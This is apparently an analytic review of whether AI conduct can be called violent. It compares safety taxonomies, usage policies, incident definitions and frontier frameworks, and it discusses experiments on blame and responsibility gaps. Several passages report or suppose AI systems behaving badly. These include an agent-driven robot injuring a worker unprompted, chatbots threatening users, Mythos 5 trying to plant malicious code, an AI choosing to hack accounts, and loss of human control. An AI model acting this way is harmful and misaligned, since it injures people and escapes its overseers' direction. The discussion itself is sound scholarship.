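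Anthropic also has rules for machines that a model controls without a person approving each step. They apply to vehicles and robots that move among people and to machinery that could strike, crush or pin someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and limits on its speed and force must not depend on the model. An ordinary warehouse robot would have to meet these requirements, while a guard robot built to ram burglars might instead break the company's ban on weapons. The policy's term for the danger of physical force in both cases is "High-risk Physical Actions".

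All three companies restrict automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and welfare unless a person reviews or supervises them. Onuoha calls the harms from such decisions algorithmic violence, but none of the companies lists them under violence. The rules may not have helped Dutch parents much. The tax authority's model chose applications for officials to check, so a person was already involved. Anthropic also exempts models that apply a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual, and the "all or nothing" rule, which did much of the damage, was a rule of that kind.

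### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Rules about content and users don't cover an agent that hurts someone when no user wanted it to. Some frameworks cover what a system does by itself, but they rarely call it "violence".

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery and colleagues complain that people who discuss AI risks use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which is true of violence. The repository sorts each risk by subject and by cause. Three codes for cause record whether the risk comes from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system, whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each code also has an option for "other".

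The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The definition doesn't restrict goals to people, so a risk can be both intentional and due to an AI system. The guard robot from the hypothetical case fits if it rammed the burglar to keep him out and expected this to break his leg. This is very close to the functional view and, like Dennett's intentional stance, doesn't require showing that the robot felt anything. The definition also covers foreseen outcomes, so the bomber who expects the night guard to die would count as acting intentionally.

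But the repository doesn't classify such cases as violence. Its list of subjects gives "violence" as an example of toxic content, alongside hate speech and pornography. The robot would fit better under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or under a lack of capability if it had simply misjudged the distance. The repository puts humiliating sexual images in a subdomain on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, although EU officials have called them gender-based violence.

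The codes describe causes, but they are easily misread as assigning blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, uses the same codes but explains the first one as "the entity responsible for the risk". A faulty sensor can cause a crash without being responsible for it in the way that a careless engineer is. If a newspaper reported that AI was "responsible" for half of all incidents, many readers would conclude that nobody at the companies was to blame, which the codes can't show.

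### Incident definitions

Governments have been developing definitions for a different purpose, which is to get companies and others to report events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights and of certain legal obligations; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could have led to such harm.

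Neither definition mentions violence, force or intention. A delivery robot that breaks a child's foot has caused an AI incident whether the injury was accidental or intended. Like Galtung, the OECD does not require intention, but it does require an event to which an AI system contributed. Galtung would count a pension rule that slowly ruins people's lives as violence, but if no AI was involved, the rule would fall outside the OECD's definitions.

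Safety frameworks use "hazard" in two senses. The OECD uses it for an event, such as a robot nearly hitting someone. Ghosh and colleagues cite the OECD for their terms but use "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, and their categories are kinds of content. A count of hazards may therefore be a count of near misses or of bad answers, depending on the organisation.

The OECD also chose 29 of 88 possible criteria for AI incident reports and made seven of them mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system was connected to it. If the report describes that connection clearly, a reader could distinguish an attacker who used a chatbot from an AI agent that hurt someone by itself.

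The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and sets a higher threshold. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers any of these outcomes: a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. If "health" includes mental health, a chatbot whose threats drove a user to a breakdown could have caused a serious incident, though a single nasty message almost certainly would not qualify.

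A person's deliberate misuse doesn't automatically take a case outside the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance addresses harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. But Freshfields points out that the guidance covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

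Reporting systems also differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm, one of seven dimensions of variation that Wei and Heim (2025) identify in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Mythos 5's failed attempt to get malicious code into a volunteer's project looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but a register that accepts only actual harm would probably leave it out.

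### Systemic risks and frontier safety frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks for providers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Violence isn't one of the four. Helping someone make nerve gas would contribute to violence and clearly belongs to the first, but helping someone stab a neighbour belongs to none of them, because under the AI Act a systemic risk must be able to spread on a large scale.

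"Loss of control", the category that sounds most like violence by an AI system, means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model could escape from its developers and never hurt anyone, and an autonomous weapon could kill a hundred people while working exactly as its owners wanted.

The leading companies' frontier safety frameworks are similar. They describe capabilities that would make a model especially dangerous and the safeguards a company promises to apply when a model reaches them. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. It addressed severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also included harmful manipulation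 and models that might undermine human control. If an agent broke one person's leg, the harm would fall far below OpenAI's threshold, although the incident might reveal a problem that could later cause much more harm.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes what people do with a model from what a model might do. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists inciting violence as an example of misuse under the Usage Policy, and describes AI that carries out AI research autonomously as a potential future risk for a different team to study. These frameworks mostly use "violence" for content or for what users do, and usually describe a system's own conduct as "malfunction", "misalignment" or "loss of control".

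None of these documents argues that only people can be violent, and their wording may reflect the fields they drew on rather than agreement among experts. Rules about content probably took much of their vocabulary from criminal law and social media moderation, which deal with what people do and post, while rules about systems took theirs from engineering, where people investigate why a machine failed. An engineer who writes "malfunction" after a robot hits a worker hasn't made a judgment about whether the robot was violent.

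### Three events in each framework

The differences between the frameworks are easier to see when they are applied to the same three cases. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that they want to beat up a neighbour, asks how to catch him alone, and gets a plan. In the second, a companion chatbot interrupts a conversation about dinner to tell its user that it will find and hurt them. In the third, an AI agent controlling a warehouse robot drives it into a worker who is in the way and breaks his leg, though nobody told it to.

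| Framework | Help with an assault | Unprompted threat | Injury by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Violent crimes | Unclear, and the test is unlikely to bring it out | Not covered |
| Llama Guard 4 | Violent crimes | Unclear, since no example mentions threats | Not covered |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Illicit/violent | Harassment/threatening | Missed unless the agent's messages contain harmful text |
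| Usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The user breaks the rules on violence | The user has broken no rule | Anthropic's rules on agents and machinery apply to whoever deployed it; the others are less specific |
| NIST's guidance | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | The same category | No clear category |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Toxic content | Toxic content, with AI as the cause | AI as the cause; the subject depends on why it happened |
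| OECD definitions | Hazard, or incident if the neighbour is hurt | Incident if it harms the user's health | Incident |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Only if serious harm follows | Only if it seriously harms the user's health | Yes, if the injury is serious |
| EU code of practice, four named risks | Too small | Too small | Too small, unless it is a sign of lost control |

Every framework about content covers the plan for the assault, but they may count it differently. Llama Guard checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately, so one conversation can produce two flags. In MIT's scheme, two careful people might well disagree about whether the cause was the human who wanted to attack someone or the AI system that answered.

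The threat shows a gap in AILuminate's wording, which bars answers that enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as threats but doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that makes a threat itself. A judge might stretch "endorse" to cover this, or decide that the chatbot was endorsing an assault, which would move the answer from nonviolent to violent crimes. The question would rarely come up, because all the prompts come from imaginary users who want something harmful. A chatbot that handled those prompts well could get an excellent grade even if it threatened friendly users.

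OpenAI's moderation tool is better suited to threats that a model makes on its own, because it classifies the words regardless of who wrote them. Usage policies are the least suited, since there is no user to punish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers breaches of several policies, so it doesn't show how many users were violent, and it couldn't include a threat that Claude made on its own.

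Most of the content frameworks cannot account for the broken leg, because the agent's command may have been "move forward two metres", which is not violent. OpenAI's tool can read the details that an agent passes to another program, but here those details would be only a direction and a distance. NIST's July 2024 guidance deliberately left out speculative risks of more advanced future systems, and most of the risks it covers are about content and information.

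The incident definitions cover the injury, but they would treat it the same way as a brake failure. Before calling the agent violent, a defender of the functional view would want to know whether it had seen the worker and expected to hit him. MIT's code for intention comes closest to recording this. Under that code, the harm was intentional if the agent chose the collision because going round would take longer, and unintentional if a camera had failed. An incident report containing only "robot struck worker, leg broken" would not distinguish the two cases.

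### The effect on reported rates

These choices can change a reported rate severalfold. Suppose a company examines 10,000 of its chatbot's replies. Twenty help someone plan an assault, 30 help someone write a threatening letter, 10 help someone burn down an empty barn, and 100 are war stories in which people die. Under AILuminate's definition of violent crimes, only the 20 assault replies count, so the rate is 0.2%. Anthropic's wording includes intimidation and property, so the replies about the letters and the barn also count, and the rate rises to 0.6%. The "violence" category in OpenAI's moderation tool should flag the war stories, so the rate would be at least 1%. NIST's category could include all 160 replies, or 1.6%.

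The numbers above are invented, but the same problem occurs in published research. In the Replika study by Zhang and colleagues, the share of harmful instances classed as harassment and violence was more than four times the share that involved physical aggression. A news story about violent chatbots could accurately cite either figure.

A category's name may not describe everything in it. People who label answers for AILuminate need to say only whether an answer breaks a rule, not which one. If a chatbot answers a prompt about assault with a racist insult, that counts as an unacceptable answer to a violent crimes prompt, even though it didn't help anyone commit assault. Under the guidance, labellers also assume benign intent when an answer is truly ambiguous, which tends to lower the rate of unacceptable answers.

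The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the definition. AILuminate has the same number of prompts about defamation as about violent crimes, and all of them are designed to elicit a bad answer, so a chatbot that fails 1% of them isn't necessarily dangerous in 1% of its ordinary conversations. Incident registers collect bad events but usually lack data on how many times the same system ran without trouble. If an agent injured one person in a million runs, a register would show one incident, while a benchmark made of single questions and answers would miss it.

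## Intention, ordinary usage and blame

Across all these views and frameworks, people disagree about whether anything can be violent without intending harm, and about whether calling an AI system violent hides the people responsible for what it does. Both disagreements are partly about how to use a word, which no experiment can settle. But people on every side also make claims that researchers can test, about what others mean by "violence", what they think machines know, and whom they blame.

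### How people use the word "violence"

In a survey for the Italian radio programme *Chiacchiericcio*, listeners sorted 22 deliberately provocative situations into "violence", "non-violence" and "it depends". About 3,300 people judged each one. Stellato, Lancia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Concept of Violence*, put the same situations to 18 open-weight language models, two of which never gave a usable answer. The listeners chose "violence" 72.3% of the time and the other 16 models 71.9%, but on some situations they were far apart:

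| Situation | Listeners who chose "violence" | Models that chose "violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone insults a person in private messages on social media | 91% | 50% |
| A group organises to insult someone in online comments | 94% | 56% |
| A group does the same and adds death threats | 99% | 94% |
| Someone on a bus touches a stranger's buttocks without consent | 98% | 88% |
| Someone stares persistently at a stranger on a bus | 46% | 19% |
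| An audience member insults a comedian during a show | 45% | 56% |
| Protesters block a road so that cars can't pass | 17% | 50% |

Stellato and colleagues suggest that the models may have a narrower idea of violence, centred on physical force. The results for death threats support this. Adding death threats to a campaign of insults raised the rate at which the models classed it as violent from 56% to 94%, while the listeners' rate was already 94% and rose only to 99%. Physical force seems to have mattered much less to the listeners. Few of them called it violence when protesters physically stopped people's cars, and more than five times as many called a private insult violence.

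The narrow definition is therefore wrong as a description of how these listeners talk. Coady could reply that he is recommending a way to use the word, not reporting how people use it. The survey also gave listeners no other word of condemnation. Someone who thought an insult cruel but not quite violent may have picked "violence" because "non-violence" sounded like approval. The listeners also did not apply the word to every insult. They split almost evenly between "violence" and "it depends" when the victim was a comedian on stage, presumably because comedians expect some heckling.

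The models' answers are weaker evidence. Two of the 16 models called all 22 situations violent but matched the listeners' majority 77% of the time, more often than most of the others. A model can evidently agree with people about violence without distinguishing violent situations from others. The models were also small, because Stellato and colleagues had to run them on a modest graphics card, so the results provide little evidence about the chatbots that most people use.

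The listeners were not a representative sample. They chose to answer, they followed the same radio station, and the researchers know nothing about their age, sex or education. Another programme's audience might be much less willing to call an insult violent.

For the debate about AI, the survey's main limitation is that every actor in it is a person who acts deliberately, so it cannot show whether listeners think a machine or an accident can be violent. In one situation that seems to bear on intention, a television guest is about to say that a category of people should be physically eliminated, and the host interrupts. Only 27% of listeners called this violence, compared with 81% of models, and Stellato and colleagues think the models gave more weight to what the guest intended. But many listeners may have been judging whether the host's interruption was violent.

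A better survey would describe the same injury as caused by a person, a company or an AI agent, deliberately in some versions and accidentally in others. It would ask whether the act was violent and, separately, whether it was wrong. If most respondents called a robot's attacks violent but not its accidents, that would refute the claim that "violent AI" is simply a misuse of language, though critics could still argue that most people are mistaken about robots.

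### Whether people think machines know and intend things

Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments of this kind about blame, though not about the word "violence". In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

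People attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people meant this only loosely, so they also offered weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but people did not prefer these for the robot.

The story itself stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, so people who agreed that the robot knew may just have been accepting the story. The story did not state what Jarvis wanted, and on average people leaned towards disagreeing that it wanted to do harm, even when it knew about the pollution. The results are still awkward for the view that only people can be violent. That view requires only intention or foresight and holds that robots have neither, but many people seem willing to attribute foresight to a robot.

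Blame followed a different pattern. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed a robot that had been lucky with the rain. People usually blame humans more when the results are worse. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human to hold responsible once someone has actually suffered, but they did not test it.

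Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who made the decision. In their stories a person and an AI system are both involved in hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated each one's blame separately, from 0 to 100:

| What happens | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
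| The person asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the person to make money, and the person decides to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI most when it chose the means itself. This is close to the functional view, on which a system's conduct is violent only if nobody else decided each step. But they blamed an AI that decided to hack the accounts less than a human who made the same decision, with ratings of 74 and 94. They also still blamed the user, who got a rating of 49 even when the AI had thought of both the goal and the crime.

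*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people blame AI systems because they imagine that the systems have feelings. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as lost business data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of those who passed a check on their answers, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". But about two thirds of participants rated the capacity of everyday AI systems for pain and pleasure at zero, and seeing AI as humanlike was at most weakly related to blaming it.

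These jurors seem to have blamed the AI for failing to meet a standard of care, as people might blame a careless clerk without considering the clerk's state of mind. If so, their blame is poor evidence that they think AI systems intend harm, and it fits negligence better than violence. The harms in the three experiments were pollution, theft and accidents, and people might judge a stabbing differently.

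Surveys can't show that a machine intends anything, as Stuart and Kneer accept, so they shouldn't change the minds of people who think present systems have no intentions. Tests that change a system's situation, like those suggested for the guard robot, could change their minds. If an agent attacked only when the attack would injure someone, it would be hard to deny that it was aiming at the injury. By contrast, the evidence on Mythos 5 suggests that it was trying to get the data, not to make the maintainer suffer. A defender of the functional view should become more doubtful if agents that cause harm usually behave the same way whatever the consequences, as a faulty brake does.

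Galtung's followers don't think violence requires intention, so they don't need any of this. But they want people to take unintended harm seriously, so they should reconsider using the word "violent" if people who hear it applied to a policy look for someone to blame, find no one and lose interest.

### The responsibility gap

An older, more abstract version of the argument about blame appears in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. This principle works well for ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are at fault, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no owner could have expected it.

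Matthias argued that machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagined a robot pet that adjusts its walk to save its battery, discovers that galloping works best, and runs into a small child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer taught it to gallop. Nobody could have predicted what it would learn, so nobody had enough control over it to be responsible. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm but it seems unfair to blame anyone. He thought society must either accept this gap or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

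*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to war. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a decision that neither of them made, much as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their grown-up children do. He argued that the aircraft can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. He thought a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

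Sparrow's example creates a problem for the view that only people can be violent. The bombing is a very clear case of violence. If the aircraft was not violent, then either nobody was or the commander was, even though he neither ordered nor expected the massacre. A defender of the view can fairly answer that a machine that acted for reasons and with full knowledge would be an agent, and that the view concerns only present systems.

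Sparrow's argument has a weak step, his claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. An officer who sends out a soldier he knows to be brutal is partly responsible for what the soldier does, although the soldier acts autonomously. One person can gain responsibility without another losing it. The officer who launches an aircraft knowing that nobody can predict its targets also seems reckless, for the same reason as the zoo manager who lets out a tiger.

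Several replies build on this. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already determines who is responsible for what, and that autonomous weapons can fit into it. Sven Nyholm compares the people who use AI systems to supervisors, who are sometimes responsible for what their staff do. These replies work well if the superior could have known about the danger, but less well if the system had behaved perfectly for years.

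Other philosophers deny there is a responsibility gap to fill. Daniel Tigard thinks ordinary moral practices are enough, since people can hold designers and users to account afterwards and correct the machine. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on developers' responsibility, objects that debugging a system after it has failed does nothing to stop companies from releasing unsafe ones. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Christian List suggests that AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as organisations do. But someone else would still have to pay an AI system's fine, as Gless and colleagues noted of robots.

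Matthias conceded more to his critics than people tend to remember. In a footnote about an elevator that learns, he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He also accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss. The responsibility gap therefore covers only harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias worried that such harm would become more and more common. That is a good reason to want insurance and compensation funds, but it makes the gap look more like a rise in accidents than a failure to punish murder.

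The philosopher John Danaher also worried that if people want someone to suffer for a terrible harm and nobody deserves to, they may pick a scapegoat. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's story on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot kills surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was a man called Woods for some participants and an AI system called EMEX2 for others.

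Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale, which Sparrow would not have expected. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The combined responsibility of pilot and general was about the same in both versions, so some of it seems to have shifted from the pilot to the general. Blaming the machine did not fully protect the general, but participants still held him less responsible than the human pilot.

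This is the only one of these experiments about killing, and its result doesn't show that the general deserved the extra blame. Danaher would say that the general may have been a scapegoat, while a sceptic about the gap would say that people rightly saw him as the supervisor. Careful investigation of real cases would help decide between them. In the Dutch benefits scandal and the UK AISI incident, investigators found many human decisions to criticise. If that keeps happening, believers in the gap should conclude that it is rare in practice. Sceptics should change their minds if investigators looking into a death find that everyone had tested, warned and supervised properly, and that the system attacked someone anyway.

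### Whether calling a system violent protects companies

Strahovnik's charge that "algorithmic violence" obscures human decisions is one version of a common worry about humanlike language. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that people who see a system as having intentions may shift responsibility from its developers to the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, describes the extreme case, in which companies evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It also acknowledges that controlled research on how such language affects people is still needed.

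Newspapers use humanlike language about AI. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how strongly a sentence's wording suggests that its subject is human, found more humanlike language in news headlines than in summaries of research papers. The verbs most typical of humanlike sentences in the news were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. These findings are not evidence about violent language, since "beat" probably refers mostly to winning games, and "AI said" is often just the shortest way to introduce a chatbot's answer.

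It is much less clear whether such wording changes whom readers blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot is the subject of active sentences. For example, it "made an error" when it recommended a dangerous cure. In the other, the company creates the chatbot as a tool and the chatbot generates the recommendation. The students rated everyone's responsibility on a scale up to 100.

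On average, the wording made almost no difference. The chatbot's responsibility rating was 50 when it was described as an agent and 49 when it was described as a tool. The company's ratings were 72 and 69, slightly higher under the agent wording, which is supposed to reduce its responsibility. Petersen and Almor found an effect only with a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility, and students with little experience blamed the chatbot more.

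They used that method because the ratings were very unevenly spread, which is reasonable. But an effect that appears only in a particular statistical model, in one sample of students, is weak support for their advice to avoid such language. The two stories also differed in content, since only the version with the agent wording mentioned an error and said the chatbot had "tried" to give accurate advice. Students who excused the company in that version may have been responding to an honest mistake rather than to the grammar.

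Larger changes in a description seem to have larger effects. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI system more responsibility when the researchers described it as an artist than as an artist's tool. Carro and Lagnado split the AI in their bank story into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A company that wanted to make people look less responsible might have more success describing its system's many components than calling the system violent.

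A jury can't legally make an AI system pay, so it matters who takes on the system's share of the blame. After mock jurors had divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide it again without one. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Removing the AI benefited the company and would have reduced the victim's compensation.

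How often this happened depends on how much of the AI's share of the blame the company should have taken. If it should have taken all of it, it took too little in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. If the AI's share should have been split among the others in proportion to their own shares, the victim or the user got too much blame in 26 of 95 judgments. The second standard seems fairer, since not everyone will agree that a company must answer for everything its AI does. Because every juror began with the option of blaming the AI, the experiment can't show that having this option left victims worse off.

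Treating an AI system like a person can also increase a company's liability. Florida's attorney general made this comparison to justify his criminal investigation of OpenAI. He could do so because people ask who else is responsible when someone does wrong, as they would ask about the employer if a security guard beat up a customer. It is too early to know whether the comparison will help him in court, but it didn't protect OpenAI from the investigation.

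The security guard is a useful comparison because employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added these shares, and the 64% total was high enough to make the employer liable for the whole award. If courts treated AI systems as employees, any blame assigned to the system would count against the company. The danger is that blame could shift away from the company if courts instead treated the system as an independent person whom the company merely introduced to the victim.

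The same comparison can expose a company or protect it, depending largely on whether the speaker names the company. For example, "OpenAI's chatbot helped a gunman" identifies the chatbot's maker, which "a chatbot helped a gunman" leaves out.

None of these experiments tested the word "violent". One that did could show people the same news story under one of three headlines, "Robot attacks worker", "Robot injures worker" or "Company's robot injures worker", and ask how much the company should pay. If readers of the first headline wanted it to pay clearly less than readers of the second did, Strahovnik's objection would be much stronger. If they wanted it to pay more, perhaps because an attack sounds like something a company should have prevented, his worry would no longer be a reason to object to the word.
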